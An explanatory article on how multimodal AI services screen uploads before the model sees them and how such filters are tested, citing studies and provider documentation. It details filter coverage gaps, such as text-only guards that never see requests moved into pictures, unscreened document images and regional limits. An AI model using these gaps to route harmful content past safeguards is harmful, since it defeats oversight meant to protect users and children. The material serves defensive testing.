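# Input moderation pipelines for multimodal AI systems and how they are tested

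## How an uploaded image or file is checked before the model sees it

AI services that accept pictures and documents often run each upload through an input filter before it reaches the main model, which writes the answer. An input filter is a program outside the model that examines an upload or a message and returns a verdict on it. The filter is part of a moderation pipeline, which starts when the service receives a file and ends when the service passes the file to the model, blocks it, flags it for human review or reports it to an authority.

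Developers also train the models themselves to refuse harmful requests, but a filter is still useful, partly because it can be updated faster. In *SHIELD*, Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025) review defences for models that take both images and text. They note that a filter can be adapted to a new kind of attack by changing its rules or classifier, while defences built into the model need costly retraining and carefully chosen data. A filter can also block material that should never reach the model. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes users who upload child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and ask for a detailed description of it; a check that runs first can stop such a request before the model responds. Each filter verdict also comes with a category and usually a score, which the operator can log, audit or attach to a report.

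### One request, from upload to verdict

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a boiler and a PDF of its 40-page manual, and asks which part is leaking. Providers document the steps that follow in scattered places, and a service may combine some of them or run them in parallel.

The service first receives the file. A PDF can arrive as encoded data in the request, as the ID of an earlier upload, or as a web address from which the service fetches it; OpenAI's *File inputs* and Anthropic's *PDF support* both list these routes. The service checks the file's type and size against its limits and links the upload to an account. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers who build on its models to associate every upload with a user and to send a stable, anonymised identifier with each request, so that a problem found later can be traced to one person without disrupting access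 for the application's other users.

The next step is decoding and conversion. Software unpacks the compressed photograph into a grid of pixels. For the PDF manual, Anthropic turns each page into an image, extracts its text and gives the model both, and OpenAI does much the same on its models with vision. The boiler request now consists of 41 images, 40 pages' worth of text and a question. However, on one route through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosting models from several companies, Claude receives only the PDF's extracted text unless the developer has switched on citations. The filter's verdict can cover the whole request only if the filter receives the same images and text as the model, and the conversion step alone doesn't guarantee that.

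Text extraction also has to handle words in photographs and scanned pages, which exist only as pixels. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns them into text that a text filter can read. OCR takes time, so some designs limit its use. *KidsNanny* (2026) describes a child-safety moderation system of the same name that runs a fast, 11.7-millisecond image check on every upload. The system calls its slower reasoning stage only when that check finds something suspicious or is inconclusive, or when OCR finds text.

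The pipeline then computes each image's perceptual hash, a short code that stays nearly the same when someone slightly alters the picture, and looks for it in a database of hashes of known illegal images. According to Anthropic's *CSAM Detection and Reporting* (2026), the company does this whenever a user sends an image to its own services. It uses hashes from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that receives reports of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). After a match, Anthropic sends NCMEC information about the input and the account, and notifies the user.

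A hash database holds only images that someone has already catalogued. To check anything else, the pipeline needs a classifier, a trained model that assigns content to categories with a score or severity level. Some classifiers have a single target, such as the one from the child-safety organisation Thorn that OpenAI runs on uploads to find uncatalogued CSAM. Anthropic's published counts give some idea of how much hash matching and classification each find, but not how much they miss. Of the 15,079 reports Anthropic sent to NCMEC between January and June 2026, 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier for new material.

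Other classifiers cover a broad content policy. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes one that sorts text and images into hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each at one of four severity levels. A service can also use a guard model, a separate AI model trained or prompted to check whether content breaks a policy. NVIDIA's *Adding Safety Checks to Multimodal Data* shows how to set one up. A vision model receives a list of 13 unsafe categories with the user's text and image, then outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and the categories violated. In that example, the same Llama 3.2 model serves as both guard and main model, called twice under different instructions. The filter is separate because it has its own call and verdict, even though it shares the main model's weights.

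By now the boiler request may have dozens of verdicts, which the pipeline has to combine. A common-sense rule is to apply the strictest one. Ren and colleagues do this for inputs that fall under several categories: if one category requires a hard block and another only requires steering the answer in a safer direction, the input is blocked. Applying the rule across the pages of a long document makes false alarms more likely. If a filter wrongly catches 1% of harmless images, and its errors on different images are independent, then a harmless request with 41 images has about a one in three chance of a false alarm (1 − 0.99<sup>41</sup> ≈ 0.34). Pages of one manual resemble each other, so the errors won't be independent and the true figure is probably lower, but long documents will still trip the filter more often than single photographs.

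The strictest-verdict rule also misses harm that no single item contains. Ren and colleagues treat this as a distinct type of attack, in which an image and a text each look harmless but are harmful together. A classifier can catch such an attack only if it sees the image and the text together, as NVIDIA's judge does.

In the last step, the pipeline either passes the request or blocks it. If the request passes, the model gets the manual, the photograph and the question. If it is blocked, the response sent to the user's software depends on the provider. Microsoft answers a blocked prompt with HTTP status 400, the web's code for a bad request, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* specifies the same code for apparent CSAM in an image. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* specifies status 200, which normally means success, with the reason for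 the block inside the message. NVIDIA returns a polite refusal that could pass for the model's own, and only an accompanying technical field shows that it came from the filter.

A person or another model then reviews the flagged item. At OpenAI, human experts look at possible child abuse only after a classifier has flagged it, and the company reports confirmed cases to NCMEC and bans the account. AWS's main documentation describes its detection as fully automated, with no human access to inputs, but the version on its European site says AWS may store and review a flagged item to determine whether it is CSAM.

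### Other safeguards around the same request

Different mechanisms produce a blocked upload, a refusal and a banned account, though all three can look to the user as if the AI won't help.

An output filter examines what the model has written or drawn. Microsoft's system uses the same family of classifiers to check both the prompt and the answer, and it marks a filtered answer as filtered instead of returning an error. The classifier that Google Cloud runs for Claude checks only images in the request, not the model's output. Agents, which are models that call other software to carry out a task, can also receive a file through a tool without any user uploading it. Microsoft therefore lets its customers place checks at four points: user input, tool call, tool response and final output. If an agent is configured to check only user input and final output, it will take in a document from a tool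 unchecked.

A model's own refusal is a product of its training and comes after the model has received and processed the upload. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle and generate several kinds of media, distinguishes system-level refusals, in which the service returns an error or nothing at all, from model-level refusals, in which the model produces words such as an apology. The open-source models in that study showed no sign of working filters, as expected, since a downloaded model comes without the surrounding service. *Harm or Humor* (2026), a benchmark of harmful jokes, found system-level refusals in commercial models, mostly Google's Gemini, which sometimes returned an empty response. It counted these as judgements of "harmful". They made up well under 1% of samples, so the choice hardly affected its results, but in a study with more blocks it would credit the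 model with decisions that a filter had made. The guard share, which is the proportion of all refusals that come from the filter, ranged from 0% to 99% across the set-ups in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026).

Microsoft filters each request as it processes it, and separately monitors accounts for recurring content or behaviour that suggests abuse. If it finds signs of abuse, it may sample the customer's prompts and answers for review, first by AI models and then by employees if necessary, and it can restrict or suspend access. The score Microsoft gives an account rises with the volume of severe content and with repeated attempts to break the model's rules. A borderline photograph might pass the input filter and still count towards a later suspension. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts for violations of all kinds in the first half of 2026, and reversed 42,000 bans on appeal.

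### Blocking and scoring

Unlike filters that block content themselves, the moderation model that OpenAI offers to developers only assesses text and images. It returns a true-or-false flag for the input overall and for each category of harm, along with a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each category. A developer can request these scores in the same call that generates an answer, and the main model "still generates normally". OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision".

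Each application sets its own threshold, the score at which a check leads to a block, a flag or a report. In OpenAI's documentation, an example frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. A homework helper for young children might block that frame, but a tool for film students should let it through. When an application streams an answer, showing words as the model produces them, OpenAI's scores arrive only once the answer is complete, so the user may have read it before the application can act.

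Microsoft offers the same choice as a setting. A control on a model can be set to "annotate", which attaches the verdict and lets the request continue, or to "annotate and block". Controls on agents can only be set to "annotate and block".

An application can use more than one threshold. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a study of text prompts only, compares a simple rule with a graded one. Under the simple rule, the filter blocks every prompt it rates as having a 0.5 or higher probability of harm. Under the graded rule, it passes prompts below 0.3 straight to the model and blocks those at 0.9 or above. For prompts in between, the model writes an answer, which the user receives only if the filter rates the answer's probability of harm below 0.5. The study sorts each request into exactly one of four outcomes: answered, refused by the model, blocked at input, or blocked at output. An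 operator who logs these outcomes separately can tell which safeguard stopped a request.

### Counting a filter's errors

Any threshold produces two kinds of mistake, and four numbers describe them. Take 1,000 uploads, of which 20 violate the policy, and an invented filter with these results:

| | Filter catches | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violating uploads | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless uploads | 49 | 931 | 980 |
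| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of all uploads that violate the policy, is 2% (20 of 1,000). Recall, the share of violating uploads that the filter catches, is 90% (18 of 20). The false positive rate, the share of harmless uploads that the filter catches, is 5% (49 of 980). Precision, the share of caught uploads that violate the policy, is about 27% (18 of 67).

So a filter that sounds good on recall and false positives is wrong nearly three times out of four when it raises an alarm. The reason is the base rate. Harmless uploads outnumber violating ones 49 to 1, and 5% of a large group is more than 90% of a small one. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*,

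precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If only 0.2% of uploads violate the policy, the same hypothetical filter's precision falls below 4%. Precision also rises quickly as violations become more common, which matters for reading published results. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* uses a test set of 720 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. That mix is sensible for measuring recall, but the filter's precision on it would be about 98%. Precision on a test set is therefore of little use for predicting precision on live traffic until someone estimates the live base rate. Recall and the false positive rate carry over better, provided that the test images resemble what users send.

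Lowering the threshold catches more of the 20 violating uploads but also flags more of the 980 harmless ones. The right threshold depends on what happens after an upload is flagged. A mistaken flag wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, while a mistaken report can give the police an innocent person's name.

### Three kinds of test

In a filter-level test, testers send uploads only to the input filter and compare its decisions with the correct ones. A model-level test measures how the main model responds to the same material with the input filters turned off or their effect removed. In an end-to-end test, testers send requests through the whole service as a user would and record the result.

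## Why testing the model does not test the filter

When a service declines to help with a picture that breaks the policy, a tester may not be able to tell whether the filter or the model was responsible. If the filter blocked the picture, the tester has learned nothing about the model, but if the model refused, the filter missed the violation.

Published safety scores usually combine the effects of the model and the filter. If a paper puts a filter in front of a model and reports that 90% of harmful requests failed, that figure measures both together, though readers will tend to credit the filter because it is the paper's subject. *0%, 45%, or 99%* reports a case of the opposite error, in which a model gets credit for its provider's filtering. For one set of disguised harmful requests, between 82% and 93% of the responses from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 came back empty, which the study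 attributes to Anthropic's content filter. The study's scoring rule counts empty responses as refusals, so the model looked almost perfectly safe. The central experiments avoided this problem by using downloadable, open-weight models.

### Counting the filter's blocks separately

Anyone who runs the filter can recover the split. In the study, a guard model reads each request first. If it judges the request unsafe, the software returns one fixed refusal text and never calls the main model. The researchers counted filter blocks by looking for responses that matched this text exactly. (A looser match would have picked up some of the main model's own refusals.) Another AI model then judged which of the remaining responses were refusals. No response can fall into both counts, so

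guard share = filter blocks / (filter blocks + model refusals).

The calculation needs only stored responses, so researchers can apply it to experiments they have already finished.

The main experiment put WildGuard, a text-only guard model, in front of two open-weight models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. The researchers sent 100 harmful prompts for each combination of model and disguise, and varied what WildGuard received.

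| What WildGuard received | Filter blocks per 100 | Model refusals per 100 | Guard share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A fixed harmless sentence, with the request itself in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as an attacker would send it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

An ordinary results table would describe all three rows in the same way, because the filter, the models and the underlying requests are the same. Only the first two situations can arise in a live service, where the filter receives only what the user sends. In the third, the testers gave the filter the undisguised text from the benchmark's records. With that text, 1% of the requests got a harmful answer, compared with between 25% and 48% in the second situation. A reader comparing those figures would assume that the 1% came from a filter that was much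 better at detecting harm.

A tester can easily give the filter the plain request instead of the text an attacker would send. According to the study, the most widely used benchmark for attacks carried in images stores both in each record without marking which is which. The researchers also read the code of four other test programs. They found no published figure inflated by this mistake, and the only demonstrated case is one of their own measurements, of a different defence in which the main model re-checks its answers. That defence's largest apparent benefit fell from 63 percentage points to 3 once it received only what an attacker would send. Testers can guard against the mistake by saving the filter's exact input with each verdict.

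The researchers thought of splitting the refusals only after collecting their first data, which is normally a reason for caution. They therefore registered two predictions and tested them on 20 new combinations. Both predictions held, and a full repeat of the experiment gave nearly the same counts.

Guard share measures how a service's refusals divide between the filter and the model, not how much harm the filter prevented. In the second situation, WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 requests in every 100, but harmful answers fell by only 9 to 20 compared with the same model running unfiltered. Many of the blocked requests would not have produced harmful answers anyway. A service can also be safe with a guard share of zero, if the model refuses every harmful request by itself. To learn what a filter adds, testers have to run the same requests with and without it.

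Outsiders have more trouble telling filter blocks from model refusals because they don't know the fixed refusal text. The study cites work by Hackett and Garraghan, who distinguished the two with few errors, but only after probing each system.

### A filter that never received the image

The 0% result comes from a coverage gap, because the filter never examined the harmful part of the request. To isolate this, the researchers sent 100 undisguised harmful requests to each of three guards twice, once as ordinary text and once as a picture of that text. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 read only text, while GuardReasoner-VL reads text and images. WildGuard blocked all 100 requests as text and none as pictures, and Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 as text and none as pictures. GuardReasoner-VL blocked 99 in either form.

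The total number of refusals hid nearly all of this. With InternVL3 behind the filter and the requests in pictures, 100 of 100 responses were refusals under GuardReasoner-VL and 91 of 100 were refusals under each text-only guard. GuardReasoner-VL produced 99 of its 100 refusals, while InternVL3 itself produced all 91 under each text-only guard.

A count of zero could still mean that a guard examined the pictures but misjudged them. To rule that out, the researchers repeated the test with two sets of harmless prompts, one ordinary and one chosen to resemble harmful requests. The table gives the number blocked out of 100.

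| Guard model | Sent as | Harmful | Harmless but suspicious-looking | Ordinary harmless |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WildGuard | Text | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| WildGuard | Picture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Picture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Text | 99 | 76 | 14 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Picture | 99 | 81 | 11 |

The two text-only guards gave the same verdict on all 300 pictures. A guard that reads pictures poorly would still raise some false alarms, and its verdicts would vary at least a little with the content. Both guards separated harmful from ordinary text well enough, so the problem lies in what reached them. The cause is known here because neither guard accepts images and the test software drops the picture before calling them. With a commercial filter that testers can't inspect, identical verdicts would show only that the picture made no difference.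 The filter might never have received the picture, or might have received it and ignored it.

Retraining or a lower threshold may help an inaccurate filter, but neither helps a filter that receives no image. The operator needs to replace that filter with one that reads images, or run text recognition in front of it. A filter that reads images can also wrongly block harmless ones. GuardReasoner-VL stopped 11 of the 100 ordinary harmless requests that came as pictures. It also stopped 81 of the harmless but suspicious-looking ones, though that set is a deliberate worst case and a poor guide to normal traffic.

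### When the filter and the model miss the same request

If there is no output filter, a harmful answer reaches the user only when the input filter misses the request and the model then complies. The rate at which this happens, among all harmful requests, is

combined failure rate = filter's miss rate × model's compliance rate on the requests the filter missed.

The first factor is 1 minus the filter's recall, which a filter-level test measures. The second factor is harder to measure because a model-level test normally reports how often the model complies with harmful requests in general, and the requests a filter misses aren't a random sample of those.

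Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful requests. Its filter misses 10% of them, and its model, when tested alone, complies with 5%. If the two fail independently, the model complies with 5% of the 100 missed requests, and users get 5 harmful answers. But if whatever fools the filter also tends to fool the model, the model might comply with 40% of the missed requests, and users would get 40 harmful answers.

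| Of 1,000 harmful requests | Independent failures | Overlapping failures |
|---|---:|---:|
| Filter misses | 100 | 100 |
| Model complies when tested alone | 50 | 50 |
| Filter misses and model complies | 5 | 40 |
| Combined failure rate | 0.5% | 4% |

The first two rows are identical, so the separate tests can't distinguish these services. The combined rate could be anywhere from 0%, if the filter blocks every request that the model would have answered, to 5%, the smaller of the two failure rates.

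Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation for two safeguards that receive the same inputs. With miss rate *m*, overall compliance rate *c*, and a correlation *ρ* between the two kinds of failure,

combined failure rate = *mc* + *ρ*√(*m*(1 − *m*)*c*(1 − *c*)).

Multiplying the two separately measured rates gives the right answer only when *ρ* is zero. The 4% in the example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54. People often recommend stacking several safeguards on the assumption that they will fail on different inputs, but according to Alotaibi and Ahmed, nobody had measured whether this was true of any pair of safeguards for language models.

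The data in *0%, 45%, or 99%* include one case of each kind. Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 of the 100 plain-text requests and missed 19, regardless of which model it protected. Pixtral gave 45 harmful answers without the filter and 9 with it. It complied with 45% of all the requests and 47% of those the filter missed, almost exactly the rate expected if the filter and the model failed independently. InternVL3 gave 5 harmful answers both with and without the filter, so the 81 blocks prevented none. It complied with 5% of all the requests but 26% of those the filter missed.

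Five answers are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably, but it is unlikely to be a coincidence. If InternVL3 failed on the same five requests in both runs, the chance that all five would be among 19 random misses is about 1 in 6,500. One plausible explanation is that a well-trained model fails on few requests, mostly odd or ambiguous ones that are also hard for a filter. A model that complies with nearly half of all requests also fails on obvious ones, which a filter catches easily. If this explanation is right, simple multiplication is most misleading for operators who have chosen a good model.

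Alotaibi and Ahmed found an error in the same direction in a larger experiment, which tested seven safeguards around two open-weight models using automated attacks that adapted to each safeguard. They estimated the failure rate of the whole stack from safeguards measured one at a time, then measured the assembled stack. The estimate was too low in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. They also underestimated the rate of needless refusals, at 60% against a measured 83%. Much of the overlap between the safeguards' failures seemed to come from the requests themselves. Among pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, differences in how easily each request drew a harmful answer from the unprotected model accounted for 71% of the association between failures. The experiment couldn't show that similar designs cause shared failures, because no pair of safeguards had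 measurably more overlap than two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model. The models were old and handled only text, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to a current image pipeline.

Two checks can miss the same cases even without an attacker. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested checks on the actions of AI agents. Two AI judges that missed 10.5% of dangerous actions individually together missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A fixed set of rules paired with one judge missed 1.3%, close to the rate expected from independent errors. A guard and a main model built on the same weights, as in NVIDIA's example, would probably share more misses than two unrelated models, but that is a guess.

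OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generator in GPT-4o, contains rare data on the second factor in a commercial service. OpenAI replayed conversations in which human testers had tried to get around the safeguards. With only the prompt and output filters active, the service produced prohibited content in 4.5% of cases. Adding the chat model's own refusals reduced this to 2.9%, so the chat model stopped roughly a third of what the filters had missed. With those refusals added, the service also turned down more acceptable requests, 14.4% instead of 5.9%. The replayed conversations were unusually hard by design, and the model would probably stop a larger share of ordinary harmful requests.

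### Testing the whole service

An end-to-end test avoids the multiplication problem because it records what the user gets. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, ran such a test on four systems that edit an uploaded image according to a written instruction. They chose 330 safe and 330 unsafe images, spread evenly over 11 categories such as violence, hate and political content, and combined every image with the same nine instructions. Three instructions were neutral, such as a request to adjust the brightness. A neutral instruction contains nothing for a text check to flag, so if a system treats safe and unsafe images differently when given one, the image must have influenced the decision.

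| System | Safe images edited, neutral instructions | Unsafe images edited, neutral instructions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 89.4% | 75.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini | 93.2% | 77.6% |
| Alibaba's Qwen Image Edit, through its API | 98.5% | 88.0% |
| Qwen Image Edit, run on the researchers' own machines | 100% | 100% |

The picture influenced Gemini and GPT Image, but much less than the wording did. When the instruction asked for something harmful, Gemini edited about 13% of the pictures and GPT Image about 18%, with almost no difference between safe and unsafe ones.

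The averages hide large differences between categories. The study reports the category figures across all nine instructions combined, so their levels aren't comparable with the table above. Gemini edited 65.2% of the safe images in the sexual category and 24.4% of the unsafe ones, and GPT Image edited 60.4% and 14.8%. For hate, GPT Image edited 65.9% of the safe images and 68.1% of the unsafe ones, so there is no sign that the image's content affected the result. The services also differed from each other. GPT Image made 70.4% of the requested edits to unsafe political images, while Gemini made 34.8%. The researchers suggest that sexual content stands out because developers have had classifiers for it for many years. That may well be true, but an end-to-end test can't confirm it. Each category figure is based on only 30 images, so the smaller differences mean little.

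Yang and colleagues recorded whether a system returned an edited picture, but didn't assess whether that picture was harmful, so the 75.8% is not a failure rate. Brightening a violent news photograph, for example, may be acceptable, and they say the right response is debatable. The block rate for harmless images also depends on which images are tested. On the study's safe images, which share themes with the unsafe ones, Gemini blocked about 11% of edits that were neutral or meant to reduce harm. On 200 everyday photographs from another collection, it blocked 3.6%.

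Outside testers normally cannot separate a model's own refusals from a filter's blocks, but they can with Qwen because it is available both as an open model and as an online service. Alibaba built the service on the same open model that the researchers ran themselves, and the open model never refused. The blocks in the service therefore almost certainly come from something Alibaba added around the model. They arrived as an error code that usually means a missing web page, so a tester who discarded errors as technical faults would have concluded that the service had no filter, as would a tester who examined only the open model. No such comparison exists for Gemini or GPT Image, so nobody outside Google or OpenAI can say what share of the refusals came from their filters.

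In its system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, which describes the product's safety testing, OpenAI sorts the results of prompts meant to produce prohibited images into three groups.

| Outcome | GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst | GPT-Image-2.5-Flare |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model generated a safe image | 77.0% | 79.4% |
| Moderation blocked the request or image | 21.9% | 19.2% |
| Unsafe image would have reached the user | 1.09% | 1.41% |

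Flare produced safe images more often than Sunburst, so it would rank higher if the models were tested without filters. With the filters included, the order reverses. More unsafe images got through with Flare because moderation stopped about 93% of what it hadn't handled safely, compared with about 95% for Sunburst. The differences are small, and OpenAI cautions that the test prompts don't reflect how often such requests occur in real use.

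Even these figures don't isolate the input filter. For the earlier ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI lists one set of classifiers for the request text, another for uploaded images, and a final check on the generated picture. If the newer version works the same way, the "blocked" row combines all three. If the upload classifiers stopped working altogether, the total might barely change as long as the final check caught the results.

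### What each test can answer

Model-level robustness tests and filter-level tests often use the same images, but they measure different things, so one cannot substitute for the other.

| | Model-level test | Filter-level test | End-to-end test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating image | Does the model refuse or comply? | Does the filter catch it? (recall) | Does the user get a harmful answer? |
| Harmless image | Does the model refuse needlessly? | Does the filter catch it wrongly? (false positive rate) | Does the user get help? |
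| Slightly altered image | Does the answer become less safe? | Does the verdict change? (flip rate) | Does the outcome change? |
| Request moved from text into a picture | Does the model still recognise the harm? | Does the filter receive the picture at all? | Do more harmful answers get through? |
| Filter unavailable | Outside the test | Does the check return an error or a false "safe"? | Does the service fail open or fail closed? |
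| Main gap | Everything the filter does | Whether the model would have refused the missed items | Which part was responsible |

End-to-end testing covers the parts of a pipeline and how they work together, including file conversion, the thresholds in force, and the order of the checks. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that safeguards in a live service usually run one after another, and that an earlier one may alter what a later one receives. Testing each part separately, even on identical inputs, may therefore not show how the whole pipeline behaves. If an operator can run only one test before launch, an end-to-end test gives the most direct evidence of what users will encounter.

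However, the results of an end-to-end test are hard to carry over to any other configuration. For example, with WildGuard in front of InternVL3 and the harmful requests sent as pictures, an end-to-end test finds 7 harmful answers in 100. That might seem tolerable, but the test does not show that the figure without the filter is 8. If the operator then replaces InternVL3 with Pixtral, the same test finds 59, although the filter is unchanged. The filter blocked nothing in either case, and a filter-level test on the same pictures would have shown this before the switch.

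End-to-end tests are also slow to show that a filter has become worse. In the invented service with independent failures, 1,000 harmful requests produce about 5 harmful answers. If the filter's miss rate rises from 10% to 15%, the expected number rises to 7 or 8, which the tester can't distinguish from chance. In a filter-level test with the same requests, misses rise from about 100 to about 150, a change too large to attribute to chance.

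An operator who controls both the filter and the model can get most of the information about them from one set of labelled images. The tester sends every image to the filter and, separately, to the model with the filter off. The paired results give the filter's recall, the model's overall compliance, and its compliance on the images the filter missed. After changing the filter, the operator only has to rerun the filter, because the model's responses are already recorded. A smaller end-to-end test can then check whether the live service behaves as expected from the paired results. If it produces more harmful answers than expected, the cause is probably in the steps between the filter and the model, such as a conversion that gives the model a page the filter never received.

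## Which images, pages and formats the filter reads

A filter can correctly judge nearly every image it examines and still miss most violations, because many uploads never reach it. The text-only guards that received no images were an extreme case. Commercial filters tend to have smaller gaps, such as not accepting a certain file type or stopping partway through a long page.

These gaps matter as much as accuracy, because the two multiply. If *k* is the share of violating uploads that the filter examines and *r* is its recall on those, then

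overall recall = *kr*.

Suppose a filter examines 60% of violating uploads and catches 95% of those. Its overall recall is 57%, and a perfect classifier would raise that only to 60%. Testers who send ordinary JPEG files straight to the filter measure its catch rate on files it examines. They can get an excellent result without learning what share of violating uploads the filter examines in practice.

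### Limits that providers publish

Providers document many coverage gaps, usually in lists of technical limits. They change these limits often, so the figures here are those they published as of October 2026, unless an older date appears.

AWS sells a filter called Amazon Bedrock Guardrails for use with the models it hosts. According to AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters*, the filter accepts only PNG and JPEG images of up to 4 MB and 8,000 × 8,000 pixels, with at most 20 in a request. If an image contains text, the filter evaluates the first 100 words. Text checking is on by default, but image checking is off until the developer selects it, so a service's guardrail could be blocking text messages without checking any images.

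The harms that Amazon's filter checks images for depend on the region. In Northern Virginia, Oregon, Frankfurt and Tokyo, it checks for hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its rules. In eight other regions, where image checking is still in preview, it doesn't check for misconduct or prompt attacks, so a company that moves its service from Frankfurt to London loses those two checks. AWS's sample code creates a guardrail in Northern Virginia, where all six are available, but sets misconduct and prompt attacks to text only, so a developer who copies it unchanged won't check images for either.

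OpenAI's moderation model has 13 categories, of which seven apply only to text: two for harassment, two for hate, two for illicit acts, and one for sexual content involving minors. If the model receives an image without text, it returns 0 for all seven, so a racist poster and a photograph of a sunset would both score 0 for hate. The response also lists the input types that each category's score applies to, which lets an application tell these zeros from real scores, but a developer who stores only the scores loses that information. OpenAI has a separate classifier for images that may show child abuse, which is available to approved organisations. Developers must call it in its own request, whereas they can add the general moderation model to the call that generates an answer.

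Google's equivalent is Model Armor, a service that screens prompts and answers for applications on any cloud. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, it screens only JPEG, PNG and BMP images of up to 4 MB, one per request, in its US and EU multi-regions. Its standard methods can't screen an image and a text in the same request, so they can't catch an image and a caption that are harmful only in combination, however good the classifier is. Google introduced image screening as a preview on 25 June 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*.

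Many customers won't get image screening even now, because they reach Model Armor through another Google product. According to Google Cloud's *Overview* of these integrations, the direct interface checks text, documents and images, but five of the six ready-made integrations check only text. The sixth, with the workplace assistant Gemini Enterprise, checks text and documents. The integration that screens requests to Gemini models on Google's developer platform is one of the five text-only ones, even though developers routinely send those models pictures. Outside products can also narrow coverage. Bifrost, a gateway that passes requests to different providers' models, sends Model Armor text but no file contents.

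Microsoft's check that judges an image together with its accompanying text accepts images from 50 × 50 to 7,200 × 7,200 pixels, up to 4 MB. It analyses only the first frame of an animated image and reads up to 1,000 characters of text inside an image. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, an overview from about 2024, gives a lower maximum of 2,048 × 2,048 pixels for its image-only check. Both figures may be correct, since they belong to different interfaces, or the older one may be out of date. Uploading an image 3,000 pixels on each side to the image-only check would show whether the lower limit still applies.

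OpenAI's moderation model doesn't classify audio, Google's Model Armor supports neither audio nor video, and Microsoft doesn't apply its content filter to audio models such as the speech-recognition model Whisper.

Language settings and rules on where data may be processed can also leave content unchecked. Until 27 February 2026, Model Armor skipped a request if the developer had specified one language and the software detected another. In August 2026, Google began to offer customers in Melbourne and Seoul a guarantee that their data would stay in the region during processing. Google clarified on 4 September that customers who used the guarantee had only the filter for sensitive data, such as card numbers. The filters for harmful content and prompt attacks became available with the guarantee in Melbourne on 24 September.

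### How much of a document the filter covers

With documents, there are more places where the filter can miss content. Suppose each of the boiler manual's 40 pages has about 500 words, or 3,000 characters, for a total of 120,000 characters.

Software first extracts the text stored in the file. Model Armor does this itself for PDFs, plain text, CSV tables and Microsoft Office documents. Amazon's guardrail accepts only text or an image when a developer calls it directly, according to AWS's *GuardrailContentBlock*. The models on the same service also accept documents, up to five per message and 4.5 MB each. So a developer can send the manual to the model as it is, but has to split it into text and images before submitting it to the guardrail. AWS's *Concepts* describes a second guardrail interface that accepts only text so far, so a developer using it would have to leave out the pictures.

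Text extraction software gets no text from a scanned page, so the text filter receives an empty string and finds nothing harmful. The operator can catch this by logging how many characters the software extracts from each page. A page with almost no characters is either blank or a picture, and should go through OCR.

Sending the filter an image of every page would leave most of the text unchecked, even though each image includes everything a reader would see, because filters limit how much text they read in an image. Amazon's filter would evaluate 100 of the 500 words on each page of the manual, and Microsoft's would read 1,000 of the 3,000 characters, but either would still return a verdict for all 40 pages. An operator can avoid this by running OCR separately, submitting the words as text, and using the page images only to check the pictures.

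Page images also increase the number of checks. The manual and the boiler photograph make 41 images, which take three requests to Amazon's filter and 41 to Model Armor. The text takes one more Model Armor request, so each upload uses 42. Google's default quota is 1,200 requests a minute for each customer project, which is enough for about 28 such uploads a minute if the service checks no answers. If a service checks only 10 of the 40 pages, chosen at random, and one page violates the policy, the filter will miss that page three times out of four.

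Model Armor doesn't screen pictures inside documents, whether the document arrives through the direct interface or through Gemini Enterprise. If the main model then receives images of the pages, as Claude and OpenAI's vision models do with PDFs, it gets pictures that the filter never examined. Checking page images closes this gap, although small photographs may lose detail. Extracting each picture at its original size preserves the detail but can miss drawings that the PDF builds out of lines and shapes. A thorough pipeline would do both, despite the extra processing.

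Long texts may also have to be split. In its overview from about 2024, Microsoft limits a text check to 10,000 characters and tells developers to split anything longer. The manual needs 12 checks if it is cut into consecutive pieces. A harmful sentence that falls across a cut may look harmless in both halves, so the pieces should overlap by more than the length of passage the filter needs to recognise the harm. With an overlap of 500 characters, each new piece advances by 9,500, and the manual needs 13 checks. The overlap helps with sentences that fall across a cut, but only a filter with a larger limit can catch a harmful meaning that depends on page 3 and page 30 together.

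Those limits have grown quickly. Model Armor measures text in tokens, the units language models divide text into, at about four characters each. The table shows how much of the manual each successive limit would cover, assuming the filter reads from the beginning.

| Date of change | Limit in tokens | Filters it applied to | Pages of the manual covered |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| May 2025 | 2,000 | All | Fewer than 3 |
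| July 2025 | 10,000 | Prompt attacks | About 13 |
| August 2026 | 65,536 | Prompt attacks, harmful content, child abuse material | All 40 |

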